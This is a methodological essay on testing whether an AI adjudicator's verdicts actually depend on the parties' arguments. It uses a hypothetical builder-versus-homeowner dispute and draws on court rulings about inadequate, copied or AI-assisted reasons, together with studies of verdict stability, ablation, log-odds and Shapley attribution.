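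Courts often respond to a serious omission by ordering a new decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Comcare v ZZRP* (2019), a former tax office employee had received compensation for depression and anxiety after alleging harassment at work in 2011. Comcare, the federal body responsible for the payments, stopped them in 2014. The law required the job to contribute to the illness "to a significant degree", and Comcare argued that other events had since made the job a minor factor. The tribunal found that the events at work had caused the illness "and still do so". This finding contradicted Comcare's conclusion but did not address how much the job still contributed. Justice Flick held that the reasons were inadequate, that this alone was enough to allow the appeal, and that the tribunal had to reconsider the case.

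Since *English v Emery*, English judges have also been able to add missing reasons when a losing party asks for permission to appeal. This can save the cost of an appeal or retrial, but the judge then writes knowing both the verdict and the complaint, and may rationalise. Cooper describes an employment case in which the judge's written reasoning could differ from the oral reasoning as long as the decision stayed the same. A verdict that stays the same when its reasons are replaced fits Schwitzgebel and Ellis's test A. Further reasons from a model would be even weaker evidence that it had considered an argument, since anyone can ask a model to defend either verdict.

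If the omission made no difference, the court may do nothing, as in *Zalys* and in Rangiah's treatment of the misconduct argument.

### How materiality differs from a counterfactual test

An omission is material if it could have affected the result. Asking whether it was material resembles ablation, in which a tester removes one argument and has the case decided again. But the tester looks at what happens without D2, while the court imagines what a judge might have decided after considering it properly.

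A court can judge two cases differently even when ablation gives the same result for both. Suppose a model ignores a valid settlement, so that p(pay) is 0.90 both with D2 and without it. Ablation shows no dependence on D2, but a court would call the omission material, because a valid settlement defeats the claim. Now suppose the settlement plainly concerns a different job, and the model reads it and correctly rejects it. Ablation might again give 0.90 both times, but a court would see no injustice.

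Ablation can also detect influence that courts cannot. If the hardship plea (D3) has some influence but the written decision shows no sign of it, the builder has nothing to point to on appeal.

Courts usually require only a realistic possibility that the result would have been different, because nobody can prove what the judge would have done. A tester can run a model many times and measure the difference, so testers have less reason to accept a mere possibility.

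### Reasons that the judge copied

Reasons copied from someone else can also leave it unclear whether the judge considered an argument, even when they address every issue. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a father and son owed the company large debts on trading accounts. The judge found for the company in a judgment taken almost entirely from its barrister's closing submissions, which the judge had in electronic form. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013) reports that about 94% of the wording was unaltered and that the judge kept all the headings.

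The Court of Appeal called the judge's extensive use of one side's text "thoroughly bad practice" and agreed that it gave the impression that he had not considered both cases independently. It still dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation, because it found that he had done the essential work of judging and that his reasons were clear enough. New Law Journal's digest, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), gives the court's general rule that judges may use one side's text extensively if they acknowledge it, but must show that they have fully considered the other side's submissions and used their own judgment.

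The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result that year in *Cojocaru*, a case about a baby's brain injury. The trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. The court held that copying alone does not displace the presumption that a judge acted with integrity and impartiality. A challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not addressed the issues independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' important claims, which was evidence of independent thought. The Supreme Court then reviewed the findings on their merits and overturned several of them.

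In *DJP v DJO*, by contrast, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award in a dispute over a railway project in India, though a much smaller share of the text was copied. Stephenson Harwood (2025) reports that at least 212 of the 451 paragraphs, or 47%, were copied. RF Arbitration's *Annulment of an ICC award* explains that they came from two earlier awards involving the same respondent and presiding arbitrator, but different lawyers and co-arbitrators. The copied text included the wrong contract terms.

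Skrine's *Singapore Court of Appeal sets aside Arbitral Award due to Extensive Copying* lists three grounds the court gave: apparent bias through prejudgment, reliance on outside considerations, and the unequal position of the arbitrators. The source of the copied text seems to have mattered more than the amount. Crinion and his father could answer the company's submissions before the judge adopted them, whereas the parties in *DJP* could not expect to answer confidential awards from other disputes. Two of the three arbitrators in *DJP* had not sat in those disputes.

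The wrong contract terms are also better evidence than the percentage. A judge may copy a passage after considering it carefully and agreeing with all of it, but anyone who checked these passages against the file should have noticed that they quoted a different contract. Even so, the court found only apparent bias, which depends on how the process would look to a fair-minded observer. The copying did not prove that the arbitrators would have decided differently if they had started from scratch.

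A search for copied text is likely to miss many one-sided decisions by models. A model can take its whole analysis from the builder's submission and rewrite it in neutral language, so the decision is as one-sided in origin as the one in *Crinion* but has no matching sentences. The presumption of judicial integrity does not carry over to models, because it rests on a judge's oath, training and professional position, and there is no comparable reason to assume that a model considered the losing side.

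### Decisions written with AI

English tribunals have applied much the same standard to judges' use of AI as to copying. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge McNall had to decide which documents the tax authority should disclose to a group of taxpayers in appeals worth about £15 million. The judge reported using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, checking the summaries for accuracy, and not using AI for legal research. The judge considered the application suitable for this approach because both sides' positions were entirely in writing and no witness's honesty was in question. The judge described the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

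The decision cites the Upper Tribunal's ruling in *Medpro*, which requires a fair reading to show that the judge exercised independent judgment. The Court of Appeal ruled on *Medpro* in January 2026. Craggs and McKay (2026), in *Back to Square One*, report that the court restored a stricter approach to late appeals, which is a separate question from how judges may use AI.

The text of *Evans* contains some evidence of independence. The judge took a middle course that neither side had proposed, ordering disclosure in four categories with some limits and refusing it in the fifth. But the text cannot show how the summaries affected the weighing. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the taxpayers' best point, and a judge who starts from it may never give that point much thought. The judge's assurance is the only evidence that this did not happen.

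In the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the court never ruled on a stronger accusation, that an arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. A consumer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam games marketplace, made that argument in asking a federal court to cancel the award. According to International Arbitration Attorney, the consumer alleged that the last brief arrived on December 23, 2024, and that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award on January 7, 2025, around the time of a planned trip to the Galápagos. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The petition raised no federal question, and the amount in dispute was below $75,000. The speed of the award is weak evidence, since a person can write 29 pages in two weeks.

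In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award that had rejected a care provider's claim for about $1.2 million (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*). The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and the provider's association gave notice almost three years after the health authority's final refusal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late, citing an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed as cited.

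The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs proof only on a balance of probabilities. The false references were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own analysis, and the award's other case references appeared only where it summarised the parties' positions. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority, but added that a court need not set aside an award if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

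Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes a different account, which the arbitrator gave to a trade publication. He said that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities and did not check them. The false citations show that nobody verified the references, but not whether the AI produced the reasoning or only added citations to it. If his account is true, deleting the citations would not have changed his verdict, so they were rationalisations in the sense used here.

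The court's standard for materiality is also weaker than a counterfactual test. It held that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly, because a party could reasonably believe that checking the cases would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Yet the judgment also discusses a real decision that upheld a 120-day notice requirement against a building contractor. An arbitrator who had checked might have found that case and dismissed the claim anyway. The court had good grounds to annul the award, since the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and could no longer trust that he had done so, but it had much less evidence that the result would have changed.

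An AI tool that checked its citations against a database would not have left the evidence the court relied on, even if the AI had done just as much of the reasoning.

### When an answer to every argument costs nothing

A human judge has limited time, so the arguments that appear in a judgment are some evidence of what the judge thought about. A model, however, can answer forty arguments as easily as four. The objection to reviewing its text is that it will write a competent answer to D2 whether or not D2 influenced the verdict.

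A written answer to an argument is weaker evidence that the argument was considered if the decision-maker would probably have written one anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose a human judge answers an argument in writing 95% of the time after considering it, and 30% of the time without considering it, perhaps by copying. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the judge considered the argument, finding an answer raises that to 76%. If the figures for an AI model are 99% and 97%, finding an answer raises the probability only from 50% to about 51%. Finding no answer would lower it to 25%, but that would happen only about 2% of the time.

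One reply is that reasons also tell the losing party why it lost and let a higher court check the decision. If a model writes that an unsigned email can restart the six years, and the local law requires a signature, the homeowner can appeal without knowing how the model works. The parties in *ARIHQ* could discover the false authorities only because the arbitrator had written them down.

Writing reasons can also improve a decision. Cooper quotes Sedley, an English judge, who observed that drafting acceptable reasons sometimes leads a decision-maker to the opposite of their initial conclusion. The Quebec Superior Court relied on the same idea to explain why an arbitrator should not delegate the drafting. A person who signs a model's draft loses much of this benefit, and a model that writes its reasons after its verdict gets none of it unless it is allowed to change the verdict.

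The reply is a good argument for requiring reasons, but it does not make them better evidence of what produced the verdict. An appeal works best when the stated reasons contain an error. In a close case, a model may be able to write legally acceptable reasons for either party, and a court that defers to reasonable decisions would uphold either version. If the order of the submissions determined which version the model wrote, no one could tell from the text. The losing party could find out by having the same model decide the case again with the submissions in the opposite order.

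## Preparing a case for testing

Before the first real test, a tester needs a record of what ought to change when the model decides the case again and how often the verdict changes by itself. Without both, the tester learns little from the new decision.

### Listing the arguments

The tester begins by listing each side's arguments and marking each one as decisive, supporting or irrelevant. A decisive argument could settle who wins. A supporting argument makes a decisive one more convincing but cannot settle who wins alone. An irrelevant argument should have no effect on the decision.

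For each argument, the tester writes down how removing it should change p(pay), the probability that the model orders the homeowner to pay. The prediction depends on who should win on the full file, so a lawyer has to decide that first. The table gives predictions for two versions of the builder's case. In version 1, the 2021 email restarted the six-year period and the settlement covered an earlier job, so the builder should win. In version 2, the email still restarted the period, but the settlement covered the extension, so the homeowner should win. B1 and B2 are the builder's replies, and D1a is the homeowner's point that the email never mentioned $18,000.

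| Argument | Mark | Effect of removal on p(pay), version 1 | Effect of removal on p(pay), version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: the claim is out of time | Decisive | Little or none | Little or none |
| D1a: the email was too vague | Supporting | Little or none | Little or none |
| D2: the 2019 settlement ended the claim | Decisive | Little or none | Large rise |
| D3: payment would be a hardship | Irrelevant | None | None |
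| B1: the email restarted the six years | Decisive | Large fall | Little or none |
| B2: the settlement covered an earlier job | Decisive | Large fall | Little or none |

A decisive argument does not always have a large predicted effect. A sound judge rejects D1 in both versions because of the email, so removing D1 should make little difference. In version 1, deleting one of the builder's replies is the sharper test, because the loss of either reply leaves a complete defence unanswered. Testing D2 requires version 2.

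The prediction for B1 also depends on where the email appears. If the shared statement of facts quotes it, a capable model can find the acknowledgement there, and deleting the builder's argument may change nothing. The tester therefore has to decide which documents go in the statement of facts and which go in a party's submission.

The tester has to write down the predictions before running the test, because almost any result can be explained afterwards. If deleting D2 changes nothing, the model may have ignored the settlement, or it may have considered and rejected it. A tester who predicted a "large rise" cannot later choose the explanation more favorable to the model. A numerical prediction, such as a rise of at least 0.30, is better.

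### When annotators disagree about the list

Real submissions are much harder to split up than this one. Arguments contain smaller arguments, as D1 contains D1a, and one fact can support several arguments. The 2021 email answers the limitation defence and also counts against the settlement, since few people acknowledge a debt they settled two years earlier. Deleting the email therefore weakens the builder's case against both defences. Parties also leave some arguments unstated. For example, the builder may not bother to argue that the work was finished, although the claim depends on it.

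The legal distinction between an issue and an argument helps to find the largest units, but not to divide them further. Annotators can disagree almost completely even when they only have to count the arguments in a text.

Two people with legal training should therefore make separate lists before either sees any output from the model. If they disagree about where one argument stops and the next starts, the tester can use the larger unit. For limitation, that means deleting D1 and D1a together, and the annotators can usually agree on what should follow from that deletion. If the smaller units matter, the tester can run the test with both ways of splitting the text and report both results.

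Disagreement about importance is more serious. One annotator might mark D3 as irrelevant and the other as supporting. A third lawyer can sometimes settle this by checking what the adjudicator has to decide. If the lawyers still disagree, the tester can measure how much the verdict depends on D3 but has no basis for calling the result right or wrong. Readers also need the original lists, because the final list doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed.

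### Checking that the model read the arguments

In a live dispute, the parties can check an account of their own arguments. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, and its international division, the ICDR, built this check into a system called the AI Arbitrator. The system opened for construction disputes in November 2025 (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It is now available for commercial disputes too, if there are only two parties, the case rests on documents alone, and both parties agree (AAA, *AI Arbitrator*). Under the July 2026 limits, it handles only claims for money and cannot give binding awards in California (AAA, *Release Notes*). Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible.

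The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025):

1. The claimant files a submission, the respondent answers it, and the claimant may reply.
2. The system summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties review and comment on the summaries.
3. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award.

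The parties never see the draft or the system's analysis of the key issues. According to the association's website, the tool does not decide cases on its own. But under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no award by March 2026, so nobody could know at that point how well the parties' check worked in real cases.

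The check responds to a complaint reported by Mayer Brown, that parties often feel the judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. The check can also expose plain errors. For example, the release notes list a known fault in which one page may wrongly state that the claimant filed no position statement, and a claimant who notices this can report it.

The homeowner's confirmation that the summary describes the settlement accurately is good evidence that the system read D2 correctly, but no evidence that the verdict depends on D2. The parties also cannot catch mistakes that come later. The same release notes describe a fault, since fixed, in which the system could use its analysis of an issue to determine the award before that analysis was complete. The American Arbitration Association accepts in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) that a good arbitrator "does not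 simply summarize what each side said" but evaluates the competing arguments.

Testers can still borrow the idea by asking the model to list each side's arguments before the other tests and comparing its answer with the annotators' list. If the model describes the signed settlement as an unsigned draft, a later finding that D2 has no effect may only reflect that misreading. Testers should ask for the list in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model decides the case with its own summary of D2 in the prompt, which may give D2 more influence than usual.

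### Easy cases and hard cases

In an easy case, lawyers agree on the answer, so a tester can tell whether a changed verdict is an improvement or a mistake. Easy cases are good for testing arguments that should have no effect, such as the hardship plea. But p(pay) in an easy case is usually close to 0 or 1, so an argument with moderate influence may not change any verdict.

In a hard case, a moderate influence can change the verdict, but so can chance. Testers can find hard cases without relying on their own opinion by looking for appeals where the judges disagreed.

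Blair-Stanek and Van Durme based each of their 500 questions on a US federal appeal in which one judge, usually on a panel of three, dissented. They left out very short decisions, which are often decided on simple procedural points, very long ones, which are hard to summarise, and disputes under state law, which varies from state to state. They then had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the strongest arguments for each side. They told it to give both sides equal strength, to avoid hinting at the result, and to change the names, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

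The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, with identical text and the temperature set to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if any of the 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14.

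Only 24 questions made all three main models unstable, about twice as many as chance would produce. A case that makes one model unstable may therefore leave another stable, so a tester has to measure stability for the model under test. All these models date from 2024, and their percentages are no guide to those of current models, but the method still works.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found none of the analyses unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question concerned a limit on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. The models' answers differed on whether the limit met this standard, and therefore on whether to uphold it. A tester who saw only one answer from each pair would have had no reason to suspect that the same model could reach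 the opposite result.

Split decisions are an imperfect proxy for hard cases. The judges disagreed after reading full briefs and the whole record, but a five-paragraph summary may make the case easier to decide, or may favour one side. The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted the questions, or that similar training may lead models to similar answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which studies how models interpret legal language, adds that the task requires a model to account for every issue in a case. A model's answers may therefore vary because of a different issue from the one that divided the judges. A lawyer should compare any model-written summaries with both the majority opinion and the dissent.

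### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the verdict changes when nothing that matters has changed. The simplest way to measure it is to run the same prompt many times.

The instability figures above are too high to use as noise floors, because a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. If a model has a 5% chance of departing from its usual answer on each run, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions with nearly unanimous answers. Even if every unstable question had split 10 to 10, two randomly chosen answers to the same question would have disagreed on only about 6% of questions for Claude 3.5, 23% for GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini 1.5.

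Identical reruns also don't measure the effect of wording. Deleting an argument changes the wording of the file as well as the case, and a model may react to the wording. The tester should therefore write several paraphrases of the full file that keep every argument and fact, and count how often the verdict changes among them. A lawyer needs to check that the paraphrases keep the legal meaning. For example, "the homeowner mentioned the debt" can't replace "the homeowner acknowledged the debt", because only acknowledging it restarts the six years. If paraphrasing alone changes 12% of verdicts and deleting the hardship plea (D3) changes 13%, the tester has no good evidence that the plea had any influence.

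The last measurement removes both submissions and leaves only the facts and the question. This gives a starting point rather than a noise rate. If the model orders payment in 90% of these runs and in 90% of runs on the full file, it may have ignored the parties' arguments, or it may have worked out the right answer from the facts alone. Removing the facts as well, so that only a builder, a homeowner and an unpaid bill remain, shows whether the model tends to favour builders. If the case is published, a confident and correct verdict on so little information would suggest that the model has memorised the result.

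The tester should save every raw answer from all of these runs, including those from which the software could not extract a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of models debated which of two texts was better. When the software could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded "A". In some pairs, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the software did not keep the raw answers, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate. In the builder's case, a default like this could make a model seem to favour whichever party comes first.

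### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the verdict departs from its usual result in 10% of runs on the unchanged file, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 25% when D2 is missing. Each condition is an arm of the experiment. The conventional choices are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of runs in each arm is then:

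n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In practice, about 100 runs in each arm are enough. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more runs. For example, telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 in each arm.

The tester must count changes the same way in both arms. If a model gives its less common verdict in 10% of runs, comparing each run with the usual verdict gives a change rate of 10%, but comparing randomly chosen pairs of runs gives 18%. A tester who used the first method for the noise floor and the second for the test would find an effect where none existed.

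Testing several arguments also raises the risk of a false alarm. With the six arguments in the table and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by six brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed in each arm to about 150.

Running the builder's case 100 times can show only how a model treats that case. The tester needs about 100 different cases to make claims about disputes in general, because a model's repeated answers to one case are so similar. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's errors were correlated when it judged the same item repeatedly, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. If changes of verdict had a correlation of 0.7, running 20 cases five times each would give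 about as much information as running 26 different cases once each.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance, at 53.9% and 52.9%, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin treats all 10,000 answers from each model as independent, but they came from asking 500 questions 20 times each. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the questions, so its answers amount to little more than 500 independent observations. The margin for 500 observations is about 4.4 points, which is too wide to rule out guessing.

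When the tester runs the same cases in both arms, a paired test such as McNemar's is the right one. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare judges. It uses only the cases where the two arms give different results. If the same cases tend to be unsteady in both arms, the test can detect a given difference with fewer cases than the formula gives.

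## Removing one argument at a time

Removing an argument (ablation) is the most direct way to measure how much a decision depends on it. The steps below apply ablation to the settlement defence (D2) in version 2 of the builder's case, where the settlement covered the extension and the homeowner should win.

### The procedure

1. Run the full file about 100 times and record every verdict. If the model answers without writing reasons first, record p(pay) as well.
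2. Delete D2 everywhere it appears and change nothing else.
3. Run the shortened file the same number of times, with the same settings and the parties in the same order.
4. Compare the two sets of results and check that any difference is larger than the noise floor.
5. Put D2 back and repeat with the next argument.

Deleting an argument everywhere is hard because the other side's reply can mention it too. The builder replies that the settlement covered an earlier job (B2), so if the tester deletes only D2, the model's input still mentions the settlement. The tester can delete D2, B2 and the settlement document together, which measures the effect of the whole dispute about the settlement. Or the tester can leave the document in the statement of facts and delete only what the parties wrote about it, which measures what their arguments add to the document. The tester should choose between these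 options when writing down the predictions.

Researchers call this method leave-one-out. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, write the score of a passage as:

score of passage j = p(answer | full prompt) − p(answer | prompt without passage j)

The "answer" is the one the model favours on the full prompt. If the homeowner wins with probability 0.90 on the full file and 0.25 without D2, D2's score is 0.65. A negative score means the passage made the model's answer less likely.

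### When log-odds show more than verdicts

A tester who looks only at verdicts can miss a large effect. If deleting one of the builder's arguments lowers p(pay) from 0.98 to 0.90, the model still orders payment at a temperature of zero. In a closer case, a deletion that lowers p(pay) from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the verdict, although the argument may have had less influence.

Log-odds put the two cases on a common scale:

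log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the probability of payment falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the odds drop from 49:1 to 9:1 and the log-odds fall by 1.69. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers the log-odds by only 0.40. Log-odds are therefore most useful in easy cases, where deleting an argument rarely changes the verdict.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, measure criminal verdicts by taking the model's raw score for "charge established" and subtracting its score for "charge not established". The sign of the difference gives the verdict, and its size shows how far the model is from changing it. If each answer is a single token, the difference equals the log-odds.

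Log-odds can also make a trivial effect look large. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but changes only about one verdict in a thousand, so a tester should report probabilities too. If the model writes a chain of thought, the tester has to calculate the log-odds from the count of verdicts, so they add no information beyond that count.

### When two defences hide each other

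Suppose the builder's 2021 email turns out to be a forgery and the settlement did cover the extension. The claim is out of time (D1) and the parties have settled it (D2), so the verdict is overdetermined. A tester runs the file with both defences, with each one alone, and with neither:

| Defences in the file | Probability that the homeowner wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
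| D2 only | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| D1 only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The leave-one-out score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 for D1 and 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 for D2. Detecting even the larger effect would take about 2,200 runs in each arm, so a tester with 100 runs would probably conclude that neither defence mattered. But deleting both lowers the homeowner's chance of winning by 0.75. The same problem appears in log-odds, which change by 0.36 and 0.19 for the single deletions and by 4.33 for deleting both.

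The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect between the arguments. Imagine starting with neither defence and adding them one at a time. The Shapley value of a defence is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. With two defences there are two orders:

- If D1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.94, adding 0.74. D2 then adds 0.01.
- If D2 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.93, adding 0.73. D1 then adds 0.02.

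Shapley value of D1 = (0.74 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.38

Shapley value of D2 = (0.73 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.37

The two values add up to 0.75, the whole effect of the defences. For any number of arguments, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the formula:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of the other arguments, including the empty set. |R| is the number of arguments in R, n is the total number of arguments, and v(R) is the probability of the verdict when the file contains only the arguments in R. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the arguments in R come before argument i.

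A Shapley value does not show whether two arguments can replace each other or only have an effect together. In version 1 of the case, the builder wins only by answering both defences. Suppose p(pay) is 0.90 with both replies and 0.10 with one or neither. Each reply then has a Shapley value of 0.40, close to the values for D1 and D2, even though neither reply raises p(pay) on its own.

The deletions show the difference. Deleting D1 and D2 separately gives effects that add up to 0.03, while deleting them together gives 0.75, so either defence works almost as well alone as with the other. Deleting either of the builder's replies gives 0.80, as does deleting both, so the builder needs both. A tester should therefore report the single and joint deletions next to any Shapley values.

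The number of decisions needed to calculate exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of arguments. The six arguments listed for the builder's case can form 64 files, or 6,400 decisions at 100 runs each, and 20 arguments can form more than a million files. Testers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but *TracLLM* reports that this works poorly with few orders and takes a great deal of computation with many. Some of the files also describe strange disputes, such as one where the builder answers a limitation defence that nobody has raised. It is usually enough to delete, as a group, the arguments that could each win the case alone. The annotators' list should already identify them.

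Cheng and colleagues used joint deletions to find out why leave-one-out missed evidence. Human annotators had marked the relevant passages for 3,279 questions. The researchers deleted those passages one at a time and then all together, and also tried keeping only those passages. They sorted the questions into four groups:

- Deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
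- No single deletion did so, but deleting all the marked passages did.
- Even deleting all of them had little effect, but the marked passages alone were enough to keep the answer, and deleting the whole document changed it. The document therefore contained the same evidence elsewhere.
- The remaining questions were mostly ones that the model could answer without the document.

A tester can sort arguments the same way. If the settlement falls into the third group, for example, the statement of facts may still describe it.

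### Arguments the model supplies itself

A model may still use an argument after it is deleted from the file. Deleting D1 removes the homeowner's limitation defence, but the model's training covered limitation periods. If the file still shows that the work finished in May 2018 and the builder sued in September 2025, a capable model may work out the defence from those dates. The verdict will then stay the same even if limitation decided it. D2 is easier to remove, because the model cannot infer a private settlement once every mention of it is gone from the file.

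Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores can reveal this. They trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents and asked them questions with six passages attached. Three passages came from the training documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on. The researchers adapted four attribution methods to tell the two kinds apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, so better adaptations may exist. But all of them rely on removing text, and a low score from any of them can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its content in training.

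If the model discusses the limitation period in its reasons for a file without D1, deleting D1 has not removed the argument. Not finding the argument in the reasons is weaker evidence that it was removed, because the model may not mention everything that influenced it. The tester can also set the dispute in an invented country and state its limitation period only in D1. The model can't know that period in advance, although it may assume one that is common elsewhere.

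The check also matters legally, because in many legal systems a court cannot apply a limitation period unless the defendant relies on it. In those systems, a model that supplies D1 itself makes an error in the homeowner's favour, and the error can't be seen from the verdict because the verdict doesn't change.

### What it means when nothing changes

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, ran a large ablation of this kind, called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial American criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.5, each played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics. The jurors decided every case with and without the defendant's courtroom statement, which was about 15 sentences long. They could acquit or choose from a list of charges, which a legal expert had scored for severity from 0 to 15.

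The verdict was the same with and without the statement in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement led to harsher verdicts on average for the person who made it. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, according to the reasons they gave. The homeowner's hardship plea (D3) could backfire in the same way, since "I have lost my job and cannot pay" may sound like an admission that the money is due.

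A tester who looked only at the average change in severity would miss many of the changed verdicts. For Kimi K2.5, the statement lowered the severity in 15.9% of comparisons and raised it in 16.3%. Almost a third of the verdicts changed, but the average rose by only 0.14 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

An unchanged verdict doesn't show that the juror ignored the statement. Wu told the lawyer not to introduce decisive new facts or make the verdict obvious, so a juror could consider a statement carefully and reasonably reach the same result. The case description might also have suggested the defence already. In one example, it included earlier threats from the person who died, so a model could take self-defence into account before the defendant raised it. Wu also recorded only the chosen charge, so a juror who became less sure of a manslaughter verdict would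 still count as unchanged.

Wu describes the result as a form of decision inertia and compares it with research suggesting that most human jurors keep their first impression. But the models decided the two versions separately, so they had no first verdict to keep. Wu also asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. They kept their verdict 70% of the time. That is close to the models' figures, but keeping an earlier answer is different from giving the same answer to two separate prompts.

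The changed verdicts may also have causes other than the missing statement. The jurors ran at a temperature of 0.2 where the software allowed it, so some would have changed their verdict on an identical file. Wu also removed both the statement and an instruction to "especially consider the speech from the defendant", so part of the measured effect may come from removing the instruction. The statements mixed legal justifications with remorse and appeals for sympathy, so removing a whole statement cannot show which of these mattered.

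The role-play limits how far the study's results apply to adjudicators. Wu's prompt told each model that its assigned background might affect its decision, but a judge should be told the opposite. The results show how models imitate individual lay jurors, without the discussion jurors would have in a real trial. A model that has to decide as a court would, and give legal reasons, might respond quite differently to the same statement.

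### Alternatives to deletion

Deleting D2 removes an argument, but it also shortens the homeowner's submission and moves the later text forward. If a model favours the side that writes more, deleting any of the homeowner's arguments will hurt the homeowner's case.

The tester can replace D2 with neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the extension's windows. But the model may treat a page about windows as a sign that the homeowner has no real defence.

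*PROSE* controls for length differently. One of its tests uses four versions of a criminal case: the full facts, a version without the inessential facts, a version without the decisive support, and the accusation alone. A sound model should find the charge established in the first two versions but not in the other two. If it rejects the version that lacks only inessential facts, it may be reacting to the amount of text. In the builder's case, the tester could write D3 at the same length as D2 and compare the effects of deleting each. Both deletions would shorten the file equally, but only deleting D2 should change the result.

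Instead of deleting an argument, the tester can weaken it, for example by changing the signed settlement to an unsigned draft. The argument keeps its place, topic and length, so this is a good test of whether the model responds to its strength. But if the verdict stays the same, the tester may not have weakened the argument enough. A bad argument may also hurt a party more than no argument would, so this test can't replace deletion.

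Changing one fact can reverse the correct result while leaving almost all the text the same. In version 1, the builder wins because the 2021 email restarted the six-year period. If the tester changes the email's date to March 2019, the new period ends in March 2025, six months before the builder sued, so the homeowner should win on D1. A model that still orders payment may have accepted the builder's argument about the email without checking the dates, or may have got the arithmetic wrong.

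*PROSE* includes 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases built on this principle. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so the charge holds in one and fails in the other. Looking at both verdicts together matters because a model that always convicts or always acquits still gets half the cases right. To get both cases in a pair right, a model must respond to the changed condition.

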